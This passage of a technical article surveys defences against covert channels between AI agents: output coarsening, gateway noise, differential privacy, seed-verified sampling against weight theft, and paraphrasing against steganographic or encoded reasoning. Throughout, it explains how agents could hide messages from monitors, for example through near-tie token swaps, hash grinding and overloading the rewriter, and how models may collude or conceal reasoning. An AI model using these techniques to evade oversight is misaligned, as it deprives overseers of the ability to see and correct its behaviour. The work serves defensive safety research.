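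The rounding has to apply to every value. In one variant, the gateway rounded only one randomly chosen colour in each pixel, to 128 levels. The receiver still got 83.3% of the lowest bits right, which was all of those in the two-thirds of values the gateway hadn't rounded and half of the rest.

Metere concedes that a sender who moves to the third-lowest bit can still send the whole hidden message. With 64 levels for each of three colours, a pixel can carry 18 bits, down from 24. Metere's 128 by 128 pixel test picture could therefore carry about 295,000 bits if its appearance didn't matter. The third-lowest bit of the blue values alone provides 16,384 bits, enough for 32 of the 512-bit keys. Rounding to 32 levels would remove that channel too, but would change values by up to 4 units, which Metere considers barely visible in bright areas.

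A sender can also hide data in the average brightness of each picture in a series. If the gateway shifts the average to one of eight levels, brightness can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per picture, compared with about 8 before. A sender who needs only one bit per picture can still send it by making the picture light or dark. To close this channel completely, the gateway would have to give every picture the same brightness, which would make many of them useless. The 3-bit limit applies only to average brightness, and the pixels can carry far more.

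Finally, an agent that sends several pictures can hide information in their order. Four pictures have 24 possible orders, which can encode about 4.6 bits. The gateway sorts them by a hash, a random-looking number calculated from each file's contents. Metere reports a residual capacity of zero, and the order adds nothing to what the pictures themselves reveal. But an agent can get the order it wants by making small changes to the pictures until their hashes sort that way, which takes about 24 attempts on average for four pictures. Sorting also ruins a series whose order matters, such as the pages of a slide deck.

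To avoid damaging legitimate pictures, the gateway exempts any that are digitally signed by a program the operator trusts, such as a chart generator. An attacker who takes over that program can use it to sign anything until it restarts.

Metere wrote all 15 hiding methods used in the tests. In most of them, the sender used a fixed method and didn't look for a way around the gateway. The 100% figure therefore shows only that these methods no longer work, while the limit of log₂ K bits applies to every method, including ones nobody has thought of. Metere presents the 15 methods as a starting set and invites others to add to it.

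### Coded bids in spectrum auctions

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used coarsening against real signalling long before language models. In 1994, it began to auction licences to use radio frequencies. Companies bid on all the licences at the same time, in rounds, and after each round the FCC published every bid and who had made it. Companies could enter any whole-dollar amount above a minimum. In a bid of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, the last three digits cost the bidder almost nothing and can carry about 10 bits.

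*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) studies an auction of 1,479 licences in 493 numbered markets, held in 1996 and 1997. Two companies, USWest and McLeod, were bidding against each other for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. USWest then bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the highest bid for 35 rounds. Cramton and Schwartz interpret the last three digits as a warning to stop bidding for Rochester. McLeod had to bid $345,000 to regain Waterloo, $58,000 more than its previous bid, and it bid for Rochester once more. USWest responded by bidding $62,378 for another of McLeod's licences, and won Rochester.

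Cramton and Schwartz searched 23,157 bids and found 37 episodes in which a company retaliated against a rival in this way. In 23 of them, the company put market numbers in its bids. Only six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, but those six won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. For the licences open to companies of any size, they paid $2.50 per person covered, while other bidders paid $4.34. Cramton and Schwartz stress that their evidence is circumstantial. They also found that prices were not noticeably lower for the licences that companies won by signalling, perhaps because companies signalled most where competition was strongest.

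The FCC later replaced typed bids with a short menu. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes the rules and compares four large auctions. In two of them, which began in 2000 and 2006, bidders chose from nine amounts: the minimum acceptable bid, 1.1 times that amount, 1.2 times, and so on, rounded. The menu limits the information in a bid's amount to log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits and prevents bidders from writing a market number in the last digits.

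In a 1995–96 auction with typed bids, 51.3% of bids were exactly the minimum. With nine choices, the figure was 98.9% in the auction that began in 2000 and 98.5% in 2006. The routing gateway formula also applies here, with the minimum bid in place of the correct route. If 1.1% of bids are above the minimum and K = 9, the amounts carry at most 0.12 bits per bid on average, far below the menu's capacity. Bajari and Yeo caution that other things also changed between the auctions, including the participating companies and the minimum opening bids, so the menu may not explain the whole difference.

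Companies could still retaliate without using the digits. In Cramton and Schwartz's data, the retaliating company got the licence it wanted in 12 of the 23 episodes with market numbers and in 7 of the 14 without them. Bajari and Yeo give an example from the 2006 auction, held after the menu was introduced. T-Mobile held the highest bid for Hawaii until Cavalier Wireless outbid it. T-Mobile immediately bid for Hawaii again and also for Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had led for more than 50 rounds and T-Mobile had never bid. Cavalier took back Columbia and never bid for Hawaii again.

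A bidder's choice among the 1,122 licences on offer can carry about 10 bits, roughly as much as the three digits did. The FCC couldn't merge a bid for Columbia with a bid for Hawaii, because the auction exists to find out who wants which licence. But this kind of signal costs more, since a company that bids for a licence it doesn't want may have to buy it.

In a 2008 auction, the FCC also hid bidders' identities until the end and cut the number of bid amounts it offered for single licences to three. By Bajari and Yeo's strictest definition, retaliation episodes fell from 38 in 2006 to 17 in 2008, although companies made more than twice as many bids.

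### What a gateway cannot merge

The choice of licence is a semantic choice, like the review time in the earlier tool call. A gateway can't remove such a choice by coarsening without making the choice itself. For example, replacing every review time with the earliest one would close a 3-bit channel, but the gateway would then be scheduling the reviews.

Zhao and colleagues have designed AgenticOS, an operating system for agents, but have not built or measured it. For highly sensitive work, they recommend fixed formats, lists of permitted values and templates. They accept that an agent can still signal by choosing among legitimate summaries or orderings, or by whether it calls a service. They also propose padding messages to a whole number of fixed-size blocks. A message of up to 4,096 characters has 4,096 possible lengths, which can carry 12 bits, while padding to blocks of 1,024 characters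 leaves four lengths, or 2 bits. Padding works only if the observer can't tell it from the text.

In open-ended tasks, a gateway often can't tell which outputs mean the same thing. If an agent writes software, the gateway could standardise the layout of the code, rename the variables and delete the comments. Two programs can still do the same job with different algorithms, and no general procedure can decide whether any two programs behave identically. The gateway can't reduce reports and explanations to a short list of actions, because the receiver reads the text itself. Pandey and colleagues exclude receivers that need free text from their guarantee for this reason.

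Coarsening can also remove details that the receiver needs. Suppose the routing assistant also estimates repair time to the minute, up to 24 hours. The estimate has 1,440 possible values and can carry 10.5 bits. Rounding it to the hour leaves 24 values, or 4.6 bits, but introduces an error of up to half an hour. Each further halving of the number of values removes only one bit and doubles the error.

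File names and web addresses can't be rounded, because a nearly correct one is useless. The gateway can still reduce their capacity if it has a list of the legitimate ones. A free choice of 40 characters from an alphabet of 64 carries 240 bits, while a choice among the 200 files in a project carries 7.6 bits. If the agent has to name a new file, the gateway has no such list to check against.

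## Randomizing outputs and taking choices away from the agent

A gateway can't merge outputs that differ in meaning, but it can sometimes replace the agent's choice with a random one. Whether this helps depends on where the randomness comes from. If the agent draws its own random numbers, it can hide a signal in them, because encrypted data looks the same as a random choice. Noise that a gateway adds after the agent has acted destroys information, provided neither the agent nor the receiver can predict or observe it. Public random numbers, which everyone can see and nobody controls, can determine a choice that the agent would otherwise make.

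### Noise added by a gateway

Suppose an agent picks one of two options and the gateway flips the choice with probability p. The capacity is

1 − h₂(p) bits per message,

where h₂ is the entropy function from the previous section. For p = 0.1 and p = 0.25, this gives the 0.53 and 0.19 bits from the first section. For p = 0.4, it gives 0.029 bits, and it reaches zero only at p = 0.5.

For K actions, let q be the probability that the wrong action arrives, with all wrong actions equally likely. Rinberg and colleagues give the capacity as

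log₂ K − h₂(q) − q log₂(K−1).

Suppose a gateway replaces an agent's action half the time with one drawn at random from all 16 possible actions. The random draw sometimes matches the original, so the action changes with probability q = 1/2 × 15/16 = 15/32. The capacity falls from 4 bits per action to 4 − 0.997 − 1.831 ≈ 1.17. If the receiver can recognise the replacements and ignore them, perhaps because they make no sense in context, the capacity rises to 2 bits per action.

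A patient sender can use nearly all of the remaining capacity. With 40% of choices flipped, it could send the same bit about 130 times and let the receiver take a majority vote, which would be right 99% of the time. Better error-correcting codes spread many bits over a long block of messages and can approach one reliable bit every 34 messages. Leaking the 512-bit encryption key from earlier sections would then take at least 17,600 messages, compared with 512 without the noise.

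If a gateway adds noise to only part of the output, the rest leaks as before. If it leaves a fraction u of the hidden bits untouched and scrambles the others, the receiver gets a fraction 0.5 + 0.5u of them right, as with the partly rounded pictures in the previous section. Metere checked this with pictures that hid data in the second-lowest bit of each blue value. When the gateway scrambled that bit in a random quarter of the picture, the receiver got 87.8% right, compared with a predicted 87.5%. When it scrambled half, the receiver got 75.5% right, compared with a predicted 75%. With suitable coding, the channel can still carry about 0.46 bits per hidden bit in the first case and 0.19 in the second, or 0.75 and 0.5 if the receiver can tell which parts the gateway left alone.

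### Differential privacy as a cap on leakage

Differential privacy, a standard developed for databases, limits how much any output can reveal. In its local form, applied here to a gateway, it requires that for any output z and any two actions a and a′ the agent might choose,

P(z|a) ≤ e^ε P(z|a′).

The output can then shift the odds between any two private states by at most a factor of e^ε, however the agent encodes them. It follows that each output leaks at most ε nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). According to *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), earlier work including *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and Steinke, 2016) gives a second limit of ε²/2 nats, which is lower when ε is below 2. Each output therefore leaks at most

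min(ε, ε²/2) nats.

If the gateway draws fresh noise every time, this cap holds after any history, so by Tailor's theorem an operator can sum it over a whole conversation.

The cap can be far above the true capacity. In the example with half of the actions replaced, an action is 17 times as likely to arrive if the agent chose it than if it chose another, so ε = ln 17 ≈ 2.83. The cap is 4.09 bits, more than 16 actions can carry even without noise. *Mutual Information Optimally Local Private Discrete Distribution Estimation* (2016) gives an exact maximum for equally likely inputs, which is 1.31 bits in this case. The table compares these limits with the capacity left by a gateway that replaces actions at random, all in bits per action:

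| ε | General cap | Exact maximum, 16 equally likely actions | Capacity with random replacement | Actions that arrive unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.045 | 0.014 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.074 | 15% |
| 2 | 2.89 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 33% |
| 2.83 | 4.09 | 1.31 | 1.17 | 53% |
| 4 | 5.77 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 78% |

The last column shows how the noise affects an honest agent. With ε = 1, the routing assistant's reports would name the route it chose only 15% of the time, because the noise corrupts the 4 bits that the task needs along with the bits that it doesn't. An honest assistant could repeat each report until the receiver was sure of the route, but a gateway that allowed this would also give a leaking assistant more chances to signal.

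Noise is therefore poorly suited to most choices between distinct actions. Randomly replacing a choice that matters to the task causes mistakes, and if the choice doesn't matter, the gateway can make it instead of the agent, which removes the whole channel. Noise works better where small errors do little harm, as with an estimated repair time or the time a message is sent (the random delays discussed earlier).

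Many systems use a looser form of differential privacy, in which the guarantee can fail with a small probability δ. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011) proves that this form puts no useful general cap on mutual information, however small ε is and even if δ is tiny. For example, a gateway that forwards one message in a million intact and blocks the rest satisfies the looser definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁶. If each message could contain a billion bits, the gateway would still leak an average of 1,000 bits per message. A short list of permitted actions avoids this problem because the log₂ K limit applies regardless of the noise.

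### Letting public random numbers break ties

In the earlier tool-call example, the agent's choice among 32 equally acceptable combinations of review time and next step could carry 5 bits. If a public random number from 0 to 31 picks the combination instead, anyone can check that the agent used the right one, and the choice carries no hidden information. A fixed rule, such as always taking the earliest time, would also close the channel, but random numbers spread the reviews over the day.

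Tailor proposed a protocol that enforces such rules before a message can reach other agents. For each message, a small program called a verifier does the following:

1. It puts the fields into canonical form, including their order, the precision of numbers and the order of tool calls. In one of Tailor's examples, an agent could write either "report" or "notify" for the same action, and the verifier admits only "report".
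2. It checks that the agent used the agreed version of the rules.
3. It checks that the random seed, the number from which the tie-breaks are calculated, came from the public schedule. The seed could combine the record so far with the output of a beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers at set times.
4. It checks that the message contains a hash of the previous record. This chains the records together, so nobody can later change or reorder them unnoticed.
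5. It checks that the content fits a restricted format, from which a fixed procedure produces the text.
6. It checks a proof that the message follows from the permitted input, the seed and the rules. This can be a cryptographic proof or a certificate from secure hardware.

The verifier rejects any message that fails a check and gives a reason. The receiver shouldn't see the reason, because the agent could use it to signal, as it could with the different error messages in the previous section.

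The seed needs to come from the public schedule because an agent that supplied its own could keep trying seeds until one produced the combination that encoded its secret. Tie-breaking also fails if the agent can influence which options count as tied. For example, it could signal by falsely declaring some of the review times unavailable, so the proof also has to cover how available times are declared.

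Producing the proofs takes most of the time. With a proof for every message, the median turn took 27.53 seconds. When Tailor required a proof only every sixth turn, the unproved turns took a median of 0.327 milliseconds, even though the verifier still ran its other checks on them. If the proved turns take as long as before, the average is about 4.6 seconds per turn.

An agent that knows which turns need a proof can follow the rules on those turns and break them on the others. To avoid this, an auditor can pick past records at random and demand evidence for them. Tailor calculates that if a fraction f of records is invalid, checking m of them finds at least one invalid record with probability 1 − (1−f)^m. If 10% are invalid, 20 checks find at least one 88% of the time, but by then the receiver has already read the messages.

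Tailor estimated leakage by training decoders to guess a hidden state from the admitted messages. In the strictest tests, on synthetic tasks, the best decoder did no better than chance, and the estimated mutual information was at most 0.064 bits. A program that searched for better ways to signal raised the decoder's accuracy by up to five percentage points. The worst-case leakage estimate was much higher, at 2.585 bits, the capacity of a free choice among six options.

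Tests with small open-weight models were less reassuring. Decoders beat guessing by only 2 percentage points on summarising and 4 on group decisions, but by 13 on tool use and 35 on planning and negotiation. Planning tasks allow many acceptable answers, and the tie-breaking rules presumably didn't cover all of them.

In a separate comparison, a gateway that only enforced a fixed format also kept decoders at the level of guessing, so Tailor's measurements don't show how much the slow proofs add. Decoders beat guessing by 31.5 points when messages were unfiltered, and recording messages for audit without rejecting any didn't change that margin.

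### Checking a model's text against an agreed seed

Public random numbers can also determine each word a language model writes. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software that runs the model uses random numbers to pick one. A common method adds a random offset to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If an agreed seed determines the offsets, in principle the prompt and the seed determine the whole text. This lets the verifier of Rinberg and colleagues, introduced earlier, check every token. It can process the finished text in one pass, often three to five times faster than generating it.

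*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly in such checks. When a token didn't match, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

The mismatches come from rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms, and a server changes that order according to how many requests it is handling. One changed token alters everything after it, so the effect can be large over a whole text. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different texts, even though the software always picked the highest-scoring token.

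Rinberg and colleagues estimated how much their verifier would slow the theft of a model's weights. A server that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day could leak a one-terabyte model in about a day. In their tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, the verifier cut the possible leakage to less than 0.5%, so the theft would take more than 200 days. Their abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1%, while the introduction gives 0.01%.

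They also considered a receiver who doesn't know the seed. In a simplified model where the seed forces a single token at 98% of positions, the server can send such a receiver at most about 0.02 bits per token, the same figure as before, provided it has little time to search for favourable texts.

A stricter system would make the server commit to each token before receiving the random numbers for the next. Forced tokens would then act like random replacements. Rinberg and colleagues' formula for this case gives 0.86 bits per token, which can't be right, since stricter conditions should not allow a larger leak. The formula counts every forced token as an error, but half of them would by chance match what the sender wanted. Correcting the error rate from 98% to 49% gives a capacity of about 0.0003 bits per token.

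### How much freedom rounding leaves

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (October 2026), tested how well an attacker can hide among the rounding errors of four open-weight models. When the verifier reran the model, between 0.40% and 1.75% of honest tokens failed to match. Between 41% and 87% of honest responses contained at least one mismatch, so a verifier that raised an alarm at every mismatch would be useless.

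Their detector relies on honest mismatches occurring mostly when two tokens are nearly tied. It first measures how often honest responses contain mismatches with gaps of various sizes. It then updates a running score after each new response, raising it when such mismatches become more common than expected. The alarm threshold keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long monitoring lasts, provided the prompts and the server's equipment stay the same.

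An attacker who didn't know the seed could leak 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, but the detector caught it every time, typically after 6 to 14 responses. An attacker who knew the seed did much better. It changed a token only where the top two were nearly tied, sending the correct token for a 0 and the runner-up for a 1. At the highest rate tested for each model, the results were:

| Model | Honest tokens that don't match | Attacker's rate, bits per token | Attacks caught within 250 responses |
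|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.030 | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.046 | 1.7% |

The attacker was hardest to catch on the models with the most rounding errors. For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built a simple alarm from the token classes that Rinberg and colleagues had proposed. It went off at the first token that was both unlikely under the seed and low in the model's ranking. The alarm flagged at least 98% of honest runs and missed every attack by the sender without the seed. Rinberg and colleagues did not design this alarm themselves, since they had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens.

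Whether 0.03 bits per token is a serious leak depends on the size of the secret. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take about 260 trillion tokens to leak. But responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged about 280 tokens, enough to carry 8.5 bits each, so the 512-bit key would leak in about 61 responses without raising an alarm. The attack requires the receiver to see the model's probabilities for the leading tokens, which some commercial services don't provide. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that a slower code could work without those probabilities.

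Operators can reduce this freedom. Karvonen and colleagues describe software that always adds numbers in the same order, so identical hardware gives identical results and the verifier can demand an exact match. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a server could settle near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order.

### What the seed does not control

In Pandey and colleagues' experiment, the compromised assistant generated up to 16 replies and sent one that matched the private fact B. An agreed seed would stop this, but the assistant must not be able to choose the seed, because picking one of 16 seeds could convey up to 4 bits per reply. The verifier also needs the full prompt, including the private records, so it has to run inside the assistant's trust boundary, as a monitor with trusted records does.

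An outside party that isn't allowed to see the records would need a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters. Proving only a sample of the computation would take less computing, and *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes sampled proofs for models with up to 70 billion parameters. Its authors work for TrueOpen, a company that plans to use the method commercially.

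A perfect match with the seed shows only that the software picked tokens correctly from the model's scores. The text can still carry hidden information. If training has taught the model to word its summaries differently when B is "yes", the verifier's copy will produce the same wording, and every token will pass. Rinberg and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover leaks that are part of a model's intended behaviour. To remove such a leak, a gateway has to restrict or rewrite the text.

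## Paraphrasing

A gateway can have a second language model reword each message while keeping its meaning, and forward only the new version. This works on ordinary text, without the fixed canonical forms described earlier. If an assistant has encoded a private fact in its wording, the receiver never sees that wording.

A paraphrase can't reveal more about the private state than the original text did, by the data-processing inequality, as long as the paraphrasing model has no other information about that state. It usually reveals less, because the model rebuilds sentences and picks words partly at random. But nobody can list all K texts the model might produce, so the log₂ K limit is of little use, and an operator has to measure how much information gets through.

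The rewriter must also be unable or unwilling to preserve the hidden message. A copy of the assistant might recognise the code and reproduce it in the new version. Operators can reduce this risk by choosing a weaker model that they trust not to know the code. Rewriting an answer is often easier than producing one, so a weaker model may still do it well.

An assistant could also put instructions to the rewriter in its message, so Metere's gateway uses a fixed prompt that presents the message as data. However, if the rewriting model is unavailable, the gateway forwards the assistant's own phrasing. An agent that could overload the rewriter could use this to bypass paraphrasing. Holding messages until the rewriter recovers would be safer but would delay honest messages too.

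### Measuring what survives

Much of the later work starts from a study by two researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, tested each hiding scheme as follows:

1. An encoder receives a question and a random message of n bits. It writes an answer that hides the message.
2. A rewriter paraphrases the answer.
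3. A decoder reads the question and the paraphrase and tries to recover the message.
4. A judge scores the answer before and after paraphrasing, to show what the hiding and the rewriting each cost.

If the decoder recovers the whole message in a fraction f of cases, they estimate the capacity as

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1−f) log₂((2ⁿ−1)/(1−f)) bits per answer.

This is the formula from the previous section for K actions with random errors, where K = 2ⁿ is the number of possible messages and 1 − f is the error rate. For long messages it is close to fn. A 30-bit message that arrives intact one time in ten gives about 2.5 bits per answer.

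The formula treats any message with an error as completely scrambled, so it can greatly underestimate the capacity. If each of the 30 bits independently arrives correctly 90% of the time, the whole message is intact in only 4% of cases. The formula then gives 1 bit, although the true capacity is 15.9 bits. Roger and Greenblatt recalculated their results with two other formulas, including one that treats each bit separately, and found that the choice of formula made little difference.

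The experiments used 256 general requests from the AlpacaEval dataset and 254 maths questions from AQUA-RAT. For the maths questions, the judge scored the quality of the explanation and ignored whether the final answer was correct, because a correct answer is easy to preserve.

Two of the six encoders adapted watermarking, which slightly changes a model's word probabilities so that its owner can later recognise the text. The other four used a model instructed to hide the message in an invented name or abbreviation, in a number, in the choice of an opening sentence, or by a method of its own. Most of these used GPT-4, with the weaker GPT-3.5 as the rewriter. One version of the rewriter received only the answer, while another also received the question and kept only information relevant to it.

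After paraphrasing, almost every scheme carried less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the invented names and the model's own methods exceeded 1 bit, and these also reduced answer quality the most. For comparison, answers from Llama 2, the model used for the watermarks, had an average entropy of 783 bits on AlpacaEval and 521 bits on AQUA-RAT.

At 3 bits per kilobyte, leaking the 512-bit encryption key from earlier sections would take about 170 kilobytes of text, or roughly 28,000 words. The 40-token summary in the earlier tool-call example is about 160 characters long, so it would carry about half a bit instead of 40 bits. This last estimate is rough because the measured rate comes from longer answers.

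The result also doesn't set an upper limit on what a better code could achieve. The instructed encoders hid at most 30 bits before paraphrasing, so the study didn't test a sender that used all the available entropy. Roger and Greenblatt argue that their encoders were probably stronger than any that models of the time would have devised unaided, because people designed them and the encoders could call language models as often as needed. But they concede that a more advanced model could find codes that people would miss. They also didn't let encoders adapt to the weaknesses of a particular rewriter, which an agent could do if it saw how the gateway changed its messages. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Baranchuk showing that error correction can protect even statistically undetectable messages against simple paraphrasing.

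### The cost of rewriting answers

Roger and Greenblatt measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred an answer to a reference answer. Paraphrasing reduced this win rate by 8% on AlpacaEval for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers. On AQUA-RAT, the reduction was very small compared with the gap between the two models.

A rewriter that sees the question might ignore the original and write its own answer. To check this, the researchers compared paraphrasing with several ways of replacing GPT-4's explanation, such as giving GPT-3.5 only the final answer and asking for a new explanation. Paraphrasing beat all of them and kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage. On maths questions, at least, a weaker model can preserve a stronger model's ideas while changing most of the wording.

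At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5 paraphrase GPT-4's answers added about 5% to the cost. It added about 50% to the time, because GPT-3.5 was only twice as fast as GPT-4. Paraphrasing also works better for tasks like explaining mathematics than for writing poetry, where the exact wording generally matters.

### What a weaker rewriter misses

A rewriter can remove a hidden message that it detects, but will preserve one that it mistakes for content. In one of Roger and Greenblatt's examples, the hidden message was the meaningless name of a town in a story. A good paraphraser should keep names, and the rewriter kept this one while changing most of the sentences.

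They give a simple estimate of this kind of leak. Suppose an encoder hides n bits per answer, and the rewriter and the receiver each notice the message with probability q, independently of each other. The message gets through when the rewriter misses it and the receiver doesn't, so the leak is about

n × q × (1−q) bits per answer.

For a 30-bit message, the leak is 7.5 bits if q = 0.5 and 2.7 bits if q = 0.9. An encoder can make up for a vigilant rewriter by hiding longer messages. The formula assumes that the receiver is no better than the rewriter at noticing hidden messages. If the encoder and receiver have agreed on where to look, the receiver finds the message nearly every time, and the leak rises to about n(1−q), which is 15 bits if q = 0.5 and 3 bits if q = 0.9.

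One remedy is to penalise answers that seem to hide something. Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-3.5 rate how suspicious each answer was, which ruled out the most blatant invented names. They then gave the encoder the same test and had it send an ordinary answer whenever its coded one looked suspicious. This encoder avoided the penalty, lost little quality and still got an average of 2 bits per answer past the rewriter.

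Some choices are hard to rewrite even for a model that notices them. If an assistant illustrates an idea with an unusual example, a weaker rewriter may not be able to think of another that works as well. If the assistant supplies a large prime number for cryptography, the rewriter may suspect that the number encodes something but be unable to generate a suitable replacement. An assistant could also signal through the order of two function calls. A rewriter can't safely swap them unless it understands the program well enough to know that the order doesn't matter.

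Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising such choices too, for example by expecting standard examples, primes from a common cryptographic library, and code that follows strict conventions. They also warn that the gap between the best model in use and the best model that can't hide messages may grow. If it does, the trusted rewriter will understand less of the text, and paraphrasing could reduce performance much more than it did in their tests.

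### Codes a model learns for its own use

A model can also hide information in text for its own later use. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and people or other models read it to check for problems. If the wording carries hidden intermediate results, the model can use them later while the reader sees only ordinary text. The model is then the sender when it writes the earlier part of the text and the receiver when it writes the later part.

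Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5 to encode reasoning in its choice of opening sentence. The model had to guess a user's political views from a biography and give opinions to match, which required working out which of 18 elections the biography referred to. It matched the user's views 54% of the time without writing any reasoning, and 80% of the time when trained to start with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for a different election. Random openings didn't help, so the gain came from the code. Paraphrasing works well against this kind of code because the signal is entirely in the wording. In the main tests, a similar code with 16 openings could carry 4 bits, but no more than 1 bit survived paraphrasing.

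The researchers gave the model that code, whereas *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) studied encoding schemes that models learned on their own when training put pressure on what they wrote in their reasoning. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, a model can learn to write a code while also learning to read it.

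If such a code replaces forbidden terms with other words, a rewriter that takes the new words literally may preserve them. According to the paper, a model under this pressure may also stop writing the harmful reasoning and carry it out internally. Paraphrasing can't help then, because the text contains nothing to remove.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) describes one way to train a rewriter for coded reasoning. The rewriter is warned that the text may contain codewords, then rewarded for narrowing the gap between how much the text helps its intended reader and how much it helps a reader who can't decode it. It loses reward if the intended reader does worse with the new text than with the original, since otherwise it could close the gap by deleting everything.

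This reward suits the oversight of reasoning better than confinement. If a hidden step helped the intended reader, the rewriter does best by writing the step out where a monitor can see it. A gateway that protects a private fact has to remove the fact altogether, even if the receiver would find it useful, so its reward should depend only on how well the receiver can do the permitted task.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for codes of this kind in a real model. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, they had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase 10,000 pieces of correct mathematical reasoning by an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then trained the base model on either the originals or the paraphrases. If the wording had carried hidden steps, the model trained on paraphrases should have done worse. Both versions were about equally accurate on MATH,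 a set of competition problems, which suggests that encoded reasoning plays no significant role in the original text. Paraphrasing the reasoning in separate chunks gave slightly worse results, but it also made the style less consistent.

The test can miss a code that partly survives paraphrasing. If the rewriter destroyed a fifth of the hidden information, accuracy might fall by only about a fifth of what the code contributed. Ordinary maths problems also gave the model little incentive to hide its reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about a model under pressure to conceal something.

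### Signals in meaning

Even perfect paraphrasing has a limit. Motwani and colleagues proved that the capacity left after ideal paraphrasing is at most the semantic entropy, the uncertainty about which meaning an agent will express. A follow-up article from the same research, *Secret Collusion*, describes the ideal rewriter. An agent first picks a meaning F and then a wording for it. The rewriter discards the wording and draws a new one that depends only on F. If C is the new text, then

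I(S;C) ≤ I(S;F) ≤ H(F).

The article gives the example of an agent that signals by talking about either birds or horses. A rewriter might replace "pigeon" with "dove", but it wouldn't change the subject from birds to horses.

If M meanings are acceptable, a leaking agent can raise H(F) to log₂ M, as in Tailor's lower bound. In the tool-call example, this limit is the 5 bits carried by the review time and the next step, about ten times the estimate for the rewritten summary. An agent may not quite reach the limit with ordinary text, because some sentences are ambiguous. As *Secret Collusion* notes, a statement that someone has wings could describe a bird or be a metaphor.

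The article also reports measurements from ChatDev, where several language-model agents write software together. Semantic entropy was low, presumably because the task left the agents few choices about what to communicate, so paraphrasing should have removed most of the possible leak. But it substantially reduced task performance, even when the rewriter saw the context. The loss on AQUA-RAT was much smaller, perhaps because agents that build on one another's messages are more sensitive to small changes than a judge reading a single explanation. The researchers expect agents in open-ended conversation to have more semantic entropy, so paraphrasing would leave a larger possible leak.

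Allowing a rewriter to change the meaning as well causes new problems. If the sender doesn't see the changed message, the two agents have different records of what the receiver was told, and their later work can diverge. If the sender does see the changed message, it can keep resending until its intended meaning gets through. The rewriter also needs to know which changes are harmless. For example, an agent that reports its tasks in an unusual order may be signalling, or it may have had to wait for an outside event that the rewriter can't see.

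Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that signals in the general pattern of a model's reasoning survive ordinary paraphrasing better than signals in particular words. Telling the rewriter which pattern to flatten cut the share of messages that arrive intact by a further 58 to 72 percentage points, but a defender who doesn't know which pattern to look for can't rely on this improvement.

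### Signals in statistics

Some signals don't correspond to any meaning or word that a reader could identify. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a "student" language model on number sequences generated by a "teacher" model. If the teacher preferred owls, the student came to prefer them too, although the data had nothing to do with owls. Seemingly harmless data could also transmit broadly harmful behaviour. The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

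The effect occurs only if the teacher and the student share the same base model. A partial mathematical explanation is that if two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs moves its weights towards the other's, even when the outputs are unrelated to the trait. How the data carry a particular trait remains unclear. In IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, Cloud says, "We don't know exactly how it works." Nature Asia's summary adds that the traits studied, such as favourite animals and trees, were simple, so more complex ones may behave differently.

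Paraphrasing is of little use on number sequences, because they have no meaning that could stay the same while the numbers change. For ordinary text, rewriting by a model with a different base from the teacher's would probably weaken the signal, because the statistics of the new text would come mainly from the rewriter. A rewriter with the same base would be a poor choice, because it might have the trait itself or fail to disturb the signal.

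A residual rate that is fairly safe in a single conversation may also be far too high for training data, because a student learns from an entire dataset. At 3 bits per kilobyte, a megabyte of paraphrased text could still carry about 3,000 bits, and picking one favourite animal out of 16 takes only 4 bits.

### Erasing a mark with repeated edits

If one round of paraphrasing leaves some of the hidden signal intact, a gateway could keep editing. Research on watermarks provides a theoretical argument that repeated editing should eventually remove the signal. The roles are reversed in that research, because the watermark's owner wants the signal to survive and the attacker, like the gateway, tries to erase it.

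*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that an attacker can erase any watermark without lowering the quality of the text, given two tools. One is a judge that measures how well a text answers the request. The other is an editor that makes small random changes, each with at least some fixed chance of preserving quality. The attacker keeps a change if the judge scores the text at least as high as the original, and otherwise tries again.

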